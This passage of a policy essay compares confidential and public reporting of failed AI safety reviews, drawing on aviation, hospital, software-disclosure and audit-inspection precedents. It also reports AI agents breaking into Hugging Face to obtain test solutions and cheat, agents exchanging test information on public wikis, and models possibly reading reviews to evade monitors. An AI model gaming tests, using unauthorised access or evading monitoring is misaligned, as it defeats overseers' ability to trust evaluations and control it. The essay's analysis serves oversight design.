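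One common measure looked reassuring but left out the part of the approach where the two aircraft collided. Near the airport, cockpit collision-avoidance systems told pilots to take evasive action 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. These systems don't give such instructions to a landing aircraft below 900 feet.

Some people had recognised the danger without the combined data. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* criticises the FAA for not acting on recommendations from local controllers and other helicopter operators. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. They could report confidentially, but they could not make their managers respond by doing so.

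Confidentiality was therefore not the main problem. NASA publishes ASRS reports without names, and the FAA could have examined its own radar data at any time. But an anonymous report in a database puts little pressure on anyone to act. An AI scheme would need someone with a duty to look for patterns and the authority to demand an answer from a developer that ignores a warning.

### Millions of reports from hospitals

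Health services copied aviation's idea. In 2003, England and Wales began the National Reporting and Learning System, to which hospitals and other providers sent reports of errors and near misses without naming patients or staff. By 2019, it was receiving about two million reports a year, roughly twenty times as many as the ASRS.

Reports of this kind can miss most of the harm. In a 2007 study in the *BMJ*, Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues compared the reports from one English hospital with the medical notes for 1,006 admissions. In the notes, they found 110 admissions in which an incident had harmed the patient, but the hospital's reporting system had picked up only six of them, about 5%.

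Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of hospital reporting systems in 2015. They found some evidence that hospitals changed procedures in response to reports, but little evidence that patients did better as a result. This is partly because few of the studies had a good comparison group, so the review doesn't prove that reporting is useless. Carl Macrae, a researcher on safety in aviation and health care, argued in 2016 that hospitals had concentrated on collecting as many incident reports as possible, while aviation put more effort into investigating the important incidents.

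An AI scheme would cover only a handful of companies, so it could avoid the hospitals' problem of having too many reports. A few good analysts could investigate every serious one.

### Why an AI company is harder to hide than a pilot

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, so a report of one altitude mistake is hard to trace among thousands of similar ones. Failed reviews of frontier developers are rare, and there are perhaps half a dozen such companies. Suppose a confidential scheme warns the industry that a developer's monitor skips an hour every night while the company copies its logs. Each rival knows that the warning isn't about itself, which leaves five candidates. Its engineers who have worked elsewhere may know that only two of those five copy their logs that way, and if only one of the two has just had reviewers in its offices, the rival can identify the developer.

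The scheme could leave out the log copying, but engineers need that detail to find the same fault. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing names from potentially damaging reports before other developers see them, but notes that readers may still be able to infer the company from the tests it ran. Partial anonymity could still help the company, because a competitor might guess its name while most customers never hear of the report, and a guess is weaker evidence in court than an admission.

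Immunity is also harder to offer. The FAA can promise a pilot leniency because it controls the penalty. An AI developer mainly fears lawsuits and losing customers and investors, and no regulator can promise that customers will keep buying its product. Kolt and colleagues suggest laws that protect companies from legal liability for taking part. Such a law would reduce the fear of lawsuits, but only secrecy would deal with the fear of losing customers and investors.

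Some mistakes at AI companies are much more like a pilot's slip. For example, an engineer might accidentally let the grader see the model's reasoning in a training task, or a contractor might connect a test to the internet by mistake. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all made the first mistake, so a warning that "a grader could see the reasoning" would reveal little about which company sent it.

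Individual employees could also report such slips directly, as pilots do, without their company's approval, but they would need legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law. An engineer who reports that colleagues skipped a step in the company's own safety policy may have no protection, because skipping it might be legal.

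The ASRS reporting deadline would suit AI quite well because it can start when somebody notices the mistake. Anthropic took seven months to discover its January 2026 break-in, so a deadline counted only from the event would have expired long before then. But the ASRS deadline can also start when the pilot should have noticed the mistake, and lawyers could dispute that date for years at a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts.

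### Channels that already exist

The leading American developers already have a private channel for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it; and dangerous capabilities.

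Developers have good reason to use the agreement when they face a shared threat. If one company discovers a trick that makes its model explain how to build a biological weapon, the same trick may well work on other companies' models, and sharing it need not embarrass anyone. The agreement fits a failed review less well. A reviewer's finding that a filter misses some languages would count as a vulnerability, but a verdict that a company exaggerated its safety would not obviously fall into any of the three groups.

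There seems to be no public data on how often members share warnings or whether any warning has led to a fix. Developers outside the Forum may not receive the warnings. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the 2025 signatories, and a careless company outside the group could need the information most.

Governments mostly collect reports of serious incidents rather than near misses. California, for example, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, which must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

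Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a broader scheme. Developers would report test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards, including safeguards that had failed. Government bodies, independent experts and other developers would receive this information, but only the government would see commercially sensitive details such as how a company trained its model. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives each company a reason to join. But this rule shuts out the companies least willing to admit mistakes, even though their users would also benefit from the warnings.

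The California report recommends starting with a narrow list of harms, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Government agencies could pass anonymised findings to other companies that would benefit. The report cites the ASRS as an example of confidential reporting, but warns that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests. It predicts that reporting will work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce.

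This condition helps explain why the Forum's agreement is more promising for sharing information about outside attacks than about a company's own failures. A developer loses little by warning its rivals about a new attack, but if it tells them that its own monitor failed for months, they could tell its customers.

### When competitors share safety information

Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. To decide whether an exchange of information is illegal, courts usually consider what the companies shared, how it affected competition and whether it had a legitimate purpose.

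Suppose three developers discover that their monitors have the same fault. Their engineers can tell one another how to fix it with little legal risk, because better monitors don't raise prices or reduce choice. The risk rises if the companies also tell one another when they plan to release their next models. The legal risk is greatest if they agree that none of them will release a model until all three have fixed the fault. That agreement might be safest for the public, but a customer could argue that the companies conspired to restrict supply.

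Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2014, the federal antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law in 2015, although it let the exemption lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. A trick that makes a model help with hacking might qualify as a cyber threat, but an engineer's mistake in a training task probably would not.

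A neutral intermediary can reduce the risk by removing prices, launch dates and technical plans before passing a report on. In aviation, the non-profit MITRE Corporation is the intermediary for data more sensitive than the ASRS handles. It receives confidential data from 45 airlines and many other organisations, removes identifying details and gives the participants combined results. The airlines compete with one another, so rivalry alone doesn't make sharing impossible. But the process can be slow. According to the NTSB, PSA Airlines said it waited three to six months to see its data in the system, and an AI developer could release a new model in that time.

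Publication avoids some of the antitrust problem. When a reviewer publishes a technical finding, customers and small competitors get it at the same time as the largest companies, so the disclosure looks much less like a private arrangement among rivals.

### Who could receive the reports

A confidential scheme depends heavily on who receives the reports. Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient that can keep secrets, understands the technology, has the resources and authority to respond, and is independent. They named the US AI Safety Institute as a key candidate. It has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

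Like NASA, CAISSI is not a regulator and can't fine a company that admits a near miss. But its independence is in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials said the White House arrangement was informal, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

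Critics worry that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, though they do not describe a finding that anyone has already changed. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Kolt and colleagues listed Kratsios's office as another possible recipient in 2024, so in their view a link to the White House does not rule a body out.

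A developer could still hold back reports without proof of interference. In 1975, knowing that the FAA could punish them was enough to make pilots hold back. A company that depends on the White House for contracts or favourable rules might fear that officials would use a damaging report against it. The public might fear instead that officials would bury the report to protect a favoured company. A recipient has to reassure both sides, which is hard without a permanent director or any published work to judge.

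Money is another limit. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the United States billions of dollars over ten years. A scheme for a few AI developers would be far smaller, but it would have to hire people who understand frontier models, whom the developers pay very well.

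The Frontier Model Forum has better access to technical staff, but its members fund it and could discourage it from putting pressure on one of them. An organisation like MITRE, with public funding, a fixed contract and no role in approving models, would be closer to NASA's role in aviation. It could send warnings to developers and give a regulator the name of any that failed to respond. Confidential nuclear reviews work similarly, since a bad grade is kept from the public but still reaches people who can act on it.

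### Which failures can stay confidential

Confidential reporting is best for mistakes that nobody outside the company would otherwise discover. An engineer who notices that a test was connected to the internet can warn the whole industry within days, and naming the company adds little to the warning. Publishing the name could even reduce the number of warnings, because employers would have more to lose from each report.

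A failed review usually concerns something the developer has already told the public. If a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and the true figure is 80%, a confidential report may help its rivals, but the company's customers will keep relying on the false figure. Anonymity also removes any fear of being named next. That fear seems to have driven much of the improvement in American workplaces after the safety regulator's press releases.

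Aviation uses public reports as well as confidential ones. The NTSB's report on the Washington collision, for example, names the airline, the Army and the FAA. An AI developer could likewise report the monitor's missing hour in confidence to help others find the same fault. If the missing hour made its public claim false, the developer would still have to correct that claim under its own name.

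## What published failures reveal to attackers and to AI models

A developer that publicly corrects a false safety claim also tells attackers that its safeguard is weaker than they thought. How much this helps them depends on what else the reviewer publishes. In the earlier example, a monitor for AI agents catches 80% of harmful actions instead of the promised 95%. The table sorts the information a report on this monitor might contain by how useful it would be to three kinds of adversary.

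| Contents of the report | People seeking misuse | Rivals or states seeking trade secrets | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict: the monitor catches 80%, not 95% | Slight help in choosing a target | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| The type of weakness: the monitor sometimes stops | A place to start looking | A hint about the design | A reason to expect gaps in monitoring |
| The method: the reviewer's test cases and how they work | Often the most useful part, because it may serve as instructions | Ideas for their own testing | Often the most useful part, because a model can learn to recognise or pass the test |
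| Details of the system: how the company built and trained it | Help in adapting a known attack | The most useful part | Useful to an agent that works inside that system |

People who want to misuse AI, such as criminals or terrorists, need a weakness in something they can reach. A report on a public chatbot's filter may help them, but most of them could do little with a report on a monitor that runs only inside the company. The company's own AI agents already work inside it, so publishing a weakness in that monitor may be fairly safe with respect to criminals but risky if the agents can read about it.

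Waiting to publish until the developer has fixed the monitor protects against misuse, but it doesn't protect trade secrets, because a rival can still learn from a description of how the company trains its models.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish flaws in software, and many now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software, and sets a date for publication. The vendor writes a patch, an update that removes the flaw. If the patch isn't ready by the deadline, the researcher publishes anyway, so the vendor can't keep the flaw secret by doing nothing.

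Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor finishes in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. In July 2025, the team began testing an additional early notice, which Willis (2025) calls "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, the team publicly names the vendor and the product and gives the deadline, but no technical details.

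The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many of the world's servers, has a shorter limit. Its developers will hold back a finished patch for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. This period starts only once they have a patch, so the flaw may stay secret for longer overall.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU has also required manufacturers to tell governments about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

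### Faster patches and more attacks

Disclosing a software vulnerability seems to make vendors patch it faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzes their data and finds a smaller effect. The raw figures, for flaws from 2001 to 2003, seem to contradict the claim, since vendors patched publicly disclosed flaws more slowly than privately disclosed ones. The reanalysis suggests that this is because researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, it estimates that private disclosure made patches take 35%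 longer on average. A revised model gives 63%. Both models fit the data poorly, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The first model also estimates that keeping flaws private delayed patches by around 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones. Vendors apparently hurried to fix severe flaws whether or not the public knew about them. If AI developers behave the same way, publication would do the least to speed up repairs of severe faults, which are the most dangerous to publish.

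Attackers respond to disclosure too. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) studied data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That figure does not show that secrecy would have been safer. Attackers had already been using these flaws for 312 days on average, and nobody could patch a flaw that only the attackers knew about. Before disclosure, attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. Disclosure brought in many more attackers, but it also let vendors and users start defending themselves, including with patches that made the attacks fail.

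The largest increases are also a poor guide to what would follow a failed AI review, because a working attack on these 18 flaws already existed, whereas a reviewer often finds a gap that nobody has exploited yet. Bilge and Dumitras studied exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw) for software in general. For flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, they found that 42% of the exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure. Even before attackers had AI, a month was therefore often too long to leave a published flaw unfixed.

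### Thirty days in public or six months in secret

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how the speed of repair and the speed of attack combine. Suppose attackers have a 0.5% chance each day of discovering a secret flaw, and publication raises this to 5%. The chance that they discover the flaw within *n* days is 1 − 0.995ⁿ if it is secret and 1 − 0.95ⁿ if it is published.

| What happens | Daily chance of discovery | Days until repair | Chance that attackers discover it first |
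|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw stays secret and the developer repairs it promptly | 0.5% | 30 | 14% |
| The reviewer publishes on day one | 5% | 30 | 79% |
| The flaw stays secret and the repair drifts | 0.5% | 180 | 59% |

The 79% chance comes from publishing too early. The developer works just as fast as in the first case, but attackers have much better odds throughout. The 59% chance comes from keeping the failure secret without putting pressure on the developer, since a small daily risk adds up over six months. A private report with a 90-day deadline would limit the chance to about 36%, even if the developer used all 90 days.

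Publication on day one could still be the best choice if it made the developer repair the flaw faster. The developer would have to finish within 17 days to do better than a private repair that takes six months, and the software estimates suggest a smaller speedup than that. If a repair takes 30 days in public and 63% longer in private, the private repair takes 49 days and the chance of discovery is 22%, far below the 79% for the public repair. With these inputs, immediate publication of an exploitable detail is hard to justify unless the developer would otherwise leave the flaw open for many months.

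### How AI has shortened the time to an attack

AI is probably raising both daily chances in the example. With it, attackers can turn a published description into an attack more quickly, and they are more likely to find a secret flaw.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) relays findings by GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet attacks, about a well-documented attack at the end of August 2026. A single operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on two print-management software flaws that had been public for four days. The agents went from an empty workspace to their first real victim in less than four hours. The campaign broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools. It used a cheap model with downloadable weights, so restrictions on the leading companies' models would not have prevented it.

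Patches can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals what the vendor changed. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI framework designed to do this.

Attackers can sometimes find a flaw from a vague hint. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, shared a patch for a web library so that other programmers could discuss it. His website received probes for the flaw within about ten minutes, according to his account quoted in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026). Madhavapeddy had also tried to produce an exploit with AI. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that one model refused for security reasons, but another wrote the exploit in under a minute from a vague description. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes that a rumour of an exploit is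 enough for an AI agent to find it.

This suggests that naming the type of weakness can be harmful even if the reviewer leaves out the method. Project Zero's early alerts reveal less, since they give only the product and the dates. Madhavapeddy's agents could also read the library's public code, whereas an outsider who hears that a developer's internal monitor sometimes stops has no code to search. A filter on a public chatbot falls in between, because anyone can send it requests but few people can see how it works.

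Statistics on the speed of attacks point the same way, but they measure different things:

- Rapid7, a security company, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the US government's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*.
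- Google compares the first exploitation with the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, 1 day before it in 2024 and an estimated 7 days before it in 2025.
- The Zero Day Clock, a website created by someone at the security company Sysdig, puts the average time from discovery to exploitation at nearly a year in 2021 and just over a day in 2026, as OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports.

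Rapid7's figures are the most relevant to publication because they count from when a flaw becomes public. Google's average can't show that publication causes attacks, since attackers who exploit a flaw a week before the patch have usually learned of it some other way. AI was not the main cause of the change in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) attributes the vast majority of that year's successful break-ins to ordinary human and systemic failures. But by September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which flaws were discovered and exploited.

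Secrecy is also losing value because people who run similar AI tools on the same code find the same flaws. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote in April that different groups were reporting the same flaw within a few days. By May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds was calling the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicate reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

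The Linux kernel documentation now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, but asks them not to publish the program that triggers it. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists other maintainers who seem to have reached similar conclusions, including those of software that directs internet traffic. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* relays a call for researchers to push for shorter deadlines instead of waiting 90 days.

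In the timing example, suppose attackers with AI tools had a 5% daily chance of finding the flaw even while it was secret. The chance of discovery before the repair was finished would be 92% with a 49-day private repair and 79% with a 30-day public one. Publication would be better as long as it made the repair any faster and did not raise the daily chance. These assumptions may sometimes be realistic for public software, but they are less plausible for a developer's internal monitor, which outsiders can't scan.

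### Faults that a patch cannot remove

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a filter for every customer at once, which gives it an advantage over most software vendors. Willis worries mainly about software patches that take months to reach people's devices because other companies have to build them into their products first. A similar delay can occur in AI when a company builds its product on an old version of another developer's model. A developer that has released a model's weights can't correct the copies people have already downloaded.

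If a fault has no known repair, such as a model's tendency to deceive its users, the period of exposure in the timing example has no end date. With the same invented inputs, attackers have a 50% chance of discovering the fault within about 138 days if it stays secret, and within 14 days if a reviewer publishes it. Secrecy gives the developer more time, which helps only if the developer uses it, for example by restricting what the model may do or adding another safeguard.

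Customers may also need to protect themselves in the meantime. A bank that learns an agent sometimes exceeds its instructions can take away the agent's permission to delete files. For this it needs the verdict and a description of the danger, but not the test cases that exposed the fault. An unrepairable fault is therefore a reason to publish the verdict sooner and withhold the test cases for much longer.

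Several developers' models may also share a weakness, so a report about one could help people misuse the others even after the named developer has fixed its own. Software vendors have the same problem when they use the same component. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws that several vendors had in common and found that the time a vendor took to patch depended on how many others shared the flaw, including vendors in different markets.

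A reviewer who suspects a shared weakness should warn the other developers before publishing, but a leak becomes more likely as more people know. Ezra and Zhang describe a recent case in which two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, leaked before the patch was ready. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure.

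AI developers have no settled equivalent of the 90-day deadline. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* pointed out that disclosure programmes still had to decide whether to accept reports of universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. They also had to decide who would assess such reports, and how long to keep them secret when the weakness affects every customer using the model through an API.

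### When an AI model reads the review

A developer may train a model on a published review, or the model may find the review online while working on a task.

Training on the report can spoil the reviewer's test, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a reviewer sends a chatbot's filter 500 dangerous requests, 40 get through, and the reviewer publishes all 500. The developer trains its next filter on text that includes them, and the new filter blocks all 500. The score rises from 92% to 100%, but the filter might still miss 8% of new dangerous requests.

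More worryingly, a model could use what it reads to behave well only during testing, or to avoid a monitor. METR thought that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, and its *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they plausibly had a motive. Such agents could use a report on their company's monitoring.

OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face to get information about a hacking test they were working on, called ExploitGym. They guessed that the company might host the solutions and sought secret information that would help them cheat, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced by the software company GRC. Noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 agents took part, and that their apparent motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

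In September, researchers found that other OpenAI agents had been using public wikis to help one another with a web research test. Willison (2026) reports that the agents exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. None of these agents is known to have used a published safety review, but they looked for information about tests and shared it publicly. A published report containing a reviewer's test cases would be much easier to obtain than files on Hugging Face's servers.

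Keeping reports out of training data would let reviewers reuse their tests and give future models less information about the weaknesses of the monitors that watch them. One way to do this is to put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in each report. Developers can then search for the string and remove the report before training. If a model can later reproduce the string, it was probably trained on a copy.

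The string works only if every developer cooperates, and news stories and blog posts would repeat the findings without it. The string also wouldn't stop a model with web access from reading the report during a task.

Excluding failed reviews from training data also has drawbacks for defenders. Engineers increasingly use AI to find faults in their own systems, and a model trained on accounts of how other monitors have failed would probably be better at this. Many people also ask chatbots about companies and products. If developers excluded every failed review, their chatbots might have only the companies' own safety claims to draw on. A developer would then have a respectable reason to keep unflattering facts out of its product's answers.

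These drawbacks come mostly from excluding verdicts and general lessons, while most of the danger comes from test cases and monitoring details. Reviewers can publish the verdicts and lessons normally and keep the sensitive material offline.

### What evaluators advise

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), also recommends openness by default. It says evaluators should explain what they tested and how, which version of the system they used, how uncertain the results are and whether they have a conflict of interest. It makes exceptions for dangerous technical content, insights that would help people misuse a model, and test questions that could end up in training data.

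The guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough detail to understand the result, but not enough to create much risk of misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, may get more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including the specific vulnerabilities, to fix the problem.

A public report on a biological weapons test would leave out the questions and answers, but it could explain how experts wrote and checked them, and perhaps include harmless invented examples. For a test of a model's safeguards, the evaluator should describe the set-up only in general terms and consider what a reader could infer. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that judging this has become harder, because an AI agent may infer more from a general description than a human reader would.

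The Canadian institute doubts that anyone can reliably keep public text out of training data. It advises evaluators to withhold part of each test and compare a model's scores on the published and withheld parts. It doesn't specify how much to withhold, but warns that a small withheld portion won't solve the problem, because a developer can generate new training material that resembles the published questions.

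The advice isn't binding. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) places it in a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes, which also includes Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU. Wide agreement on the three audiences would still be useful because a developer that wanted to withhold more would have to explain why its case was different.

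### Attacks on METR

A reviewer still has to store the material it doesn't publish. METR holds outputs from unreleased models, credentials for models without their usual safeguards, and confidential facts about training methods, release dates and internal incidents. An attacker who wants this material has a reason to target METR instead of waiting for its reports.

METR (2026) disclosed two such attacks in August. In March, someone stole a credential from an application that a researcher had accidentally left open to the internet, and used it for three weeks to run publicly available AI models. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had supplied it free, so it was not a direct financial loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses models very heavily.

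In May, hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and also tried to trick its staff. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was meant to contain nothing sensitive but included some material from private models. An independent security researcher found the fault and reported it privately, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had briefly probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the fault.

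METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information and called both near misses. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public website from its internal systems and improved its monitoring for unusual activity. Its account is a good example of a published failure because it describes the causes in enough detail for other evaluators to check their own systems, and it came out after METR had fixed the weaknesses.

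The attacks also weaken the argument that confidential review is automatically safe. If a developer shares a full report with a reviewer, a regulator and five rivals, someone could steal it from any of the seven. A small non-profit may find it harder to protect its copy than a large AI company would. Having reviewers work on site reduces this risk if they take no copies away.

### Security as a reason for redaction

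A developer that removes a passage from a review for security reasons may be right about the danger and still benefit from hiding something embarrassing. For example, it might remove both the monitor's 80% catch rate and the explanation of when the monitor stops. The explanation could help someone evade the monitor, so the developer has a good case for withholding it until it fixes the problem. An attacker would learn little from the catch rate except that an attempt has a one-in-five chance of escaping notice, but customers would learn that the developer's claim was false.

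How long a redaction should last also depends on the reason the developer gives. Concern about misuse usually justifies a delay, because it becomes much weaker once every affected developer has fixed the fault. Trade secrets can justify a permanent redaction, and Anthropic cited competitors rather than attackers when it removed most of METR's most informative evidence in November 2026. Even a legitimate redaction of this kind can leave a safety claim without public evidence to support it.

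Outsiders can check whether a company redacts its reports consistently. If it publishes its monitor's catch rate when the rate is 97% but redacts it when the rate is 80%, security is unlikely to be the main reason, because both figures are the same kind of information. To find this pattern, someone independent would have to read the full versions of several reports, with both good and bad results, and compare what the company removed from each.

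## Publishing late, in part, or only if the fault is not fixed

A reviewer can announce a verdict months before releasing the evidence, give some readers more detail than others, or threaten to publish unless the developer fixes the fault. Accounting firms in the United States have faced that kind of threat by law since 2002.

### The audit regulator's twelve-month rule

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The Board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

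Each inspection report has a public part and a part that starts out private. The public part describes, without naming the clients, audits in which the firm didn't gather enough evidence for its opinion. The private part criticises the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its staff. For example, if inspectors find several audits in which partners simply accepted the client's estimate of its property's value, they describe those audits in the public part. If they also conclude that the firm doesn't teach its partners to challenge such estimates, they put that in the private part.

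The firm then has twelve months from the date of the report to correct the weakness. It sends the PCAOB evidence of what it has changed. If the changes satisfy the board, the Act forbids it to publish the criticism. Otherwise the board publishes it, although the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the decision. The board said in 2006 that it looks for substantial progress made in good faith, so a firm can keep a criticism private while some of the weakness remains.

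Publication seems to hurt audit firms. Albert Nagy found in 2014 that they tended to lose clients after the PCAOB published criticisms they had failed to address. But most firms in this position have been small, and their clients can easily find another auditor. A multinational has only four large firms to choose from, much as a business that needs a top AI model has only a few developers.

Nagy's result concerns firms that failed to satisfy the board, but the rule is mainly meant to make firms fix their faults and so avoid publication. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this works, because the successful cases stay secret.

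Clients also seem to have lost some useful information because of the secrecy. Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another, perhaps too gently, and published an overall opinion. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in 2005 that firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after a bad one. In 2010, Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found no such response to the PCAOB's public reports, which leave out the criticisms of quality control and give no overall verdict.

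When the PCAOB does publish, it can be years late. It reported in May 2008 on its 2007 inspection of Deloitte but did not release its criticisms of the firm's quality control until October 2011. With the same delay, the public would only now be learning of faults that a reviewer found at an AI company in mid-2023.

Firms can also cheat. KPMG had a run of poor inspection results, and between 2015 and 2017 some of its senior staff obtained confidential lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked the papers for some of them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that learned which of its systems a reviewer would test could similarly prepare those systems beforehand.

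Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports better inspection results at the six largest firms, and Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, describes continued improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. The twelve-month rule can't fully explain these improvements, because it also applied in years when results got worse.

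The PCAOB is meanwhile reconsidering how it supervises quality control. According to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to revamp both the inspections and a new quality control standard. Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*, expects the standard to take effect on 15 December 2026. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop the standard's requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. The board can't drop the twelve-month rule, because Congress wrote it into the Act.

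### What a developer may remove

An audit firm can comment on a draft inspection report, but the PCAOB decides what the report contains. AI developers usually have more control, though Charnock and colleagues propose giving them only a narrow right to redact.

Their proposal resembles a rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to somebody else, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

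Developers could use the phrase "commercially sensitive" to hide bad results. A developer that claims its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions will lose sales if customers learn that the true figure is 80%, so it could argue that the 80% is commercially sensitive. The rule would be harder to abuse if the reviewer and developer agreed before testing began which figures to publish, because the developer couldn't then hide only the bad ones.

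Charnock and colleagues would also give the developer limited time to point out errors and request redactions. The reviewer would then publish any unresolved disagreement alongside the findings. In its response, the developer could name the person responsible for each promised repair and give a date for it.

Under the proposed quarterly reports, the time a developer has to repair a fault before publication would depend on when in the quarter the reviewer finds it. A fault found on the second day would leave nearly three months for repair, while one found on the last day would leave almost no time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could recommend a repair period for each concern, which would remove this element of luck.

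### Different reports for different readers

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a system with several versions of each result. These organisations are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. In September 2026 California passed a law, SB 813, that lets the state designate them, though no developer has to use one.

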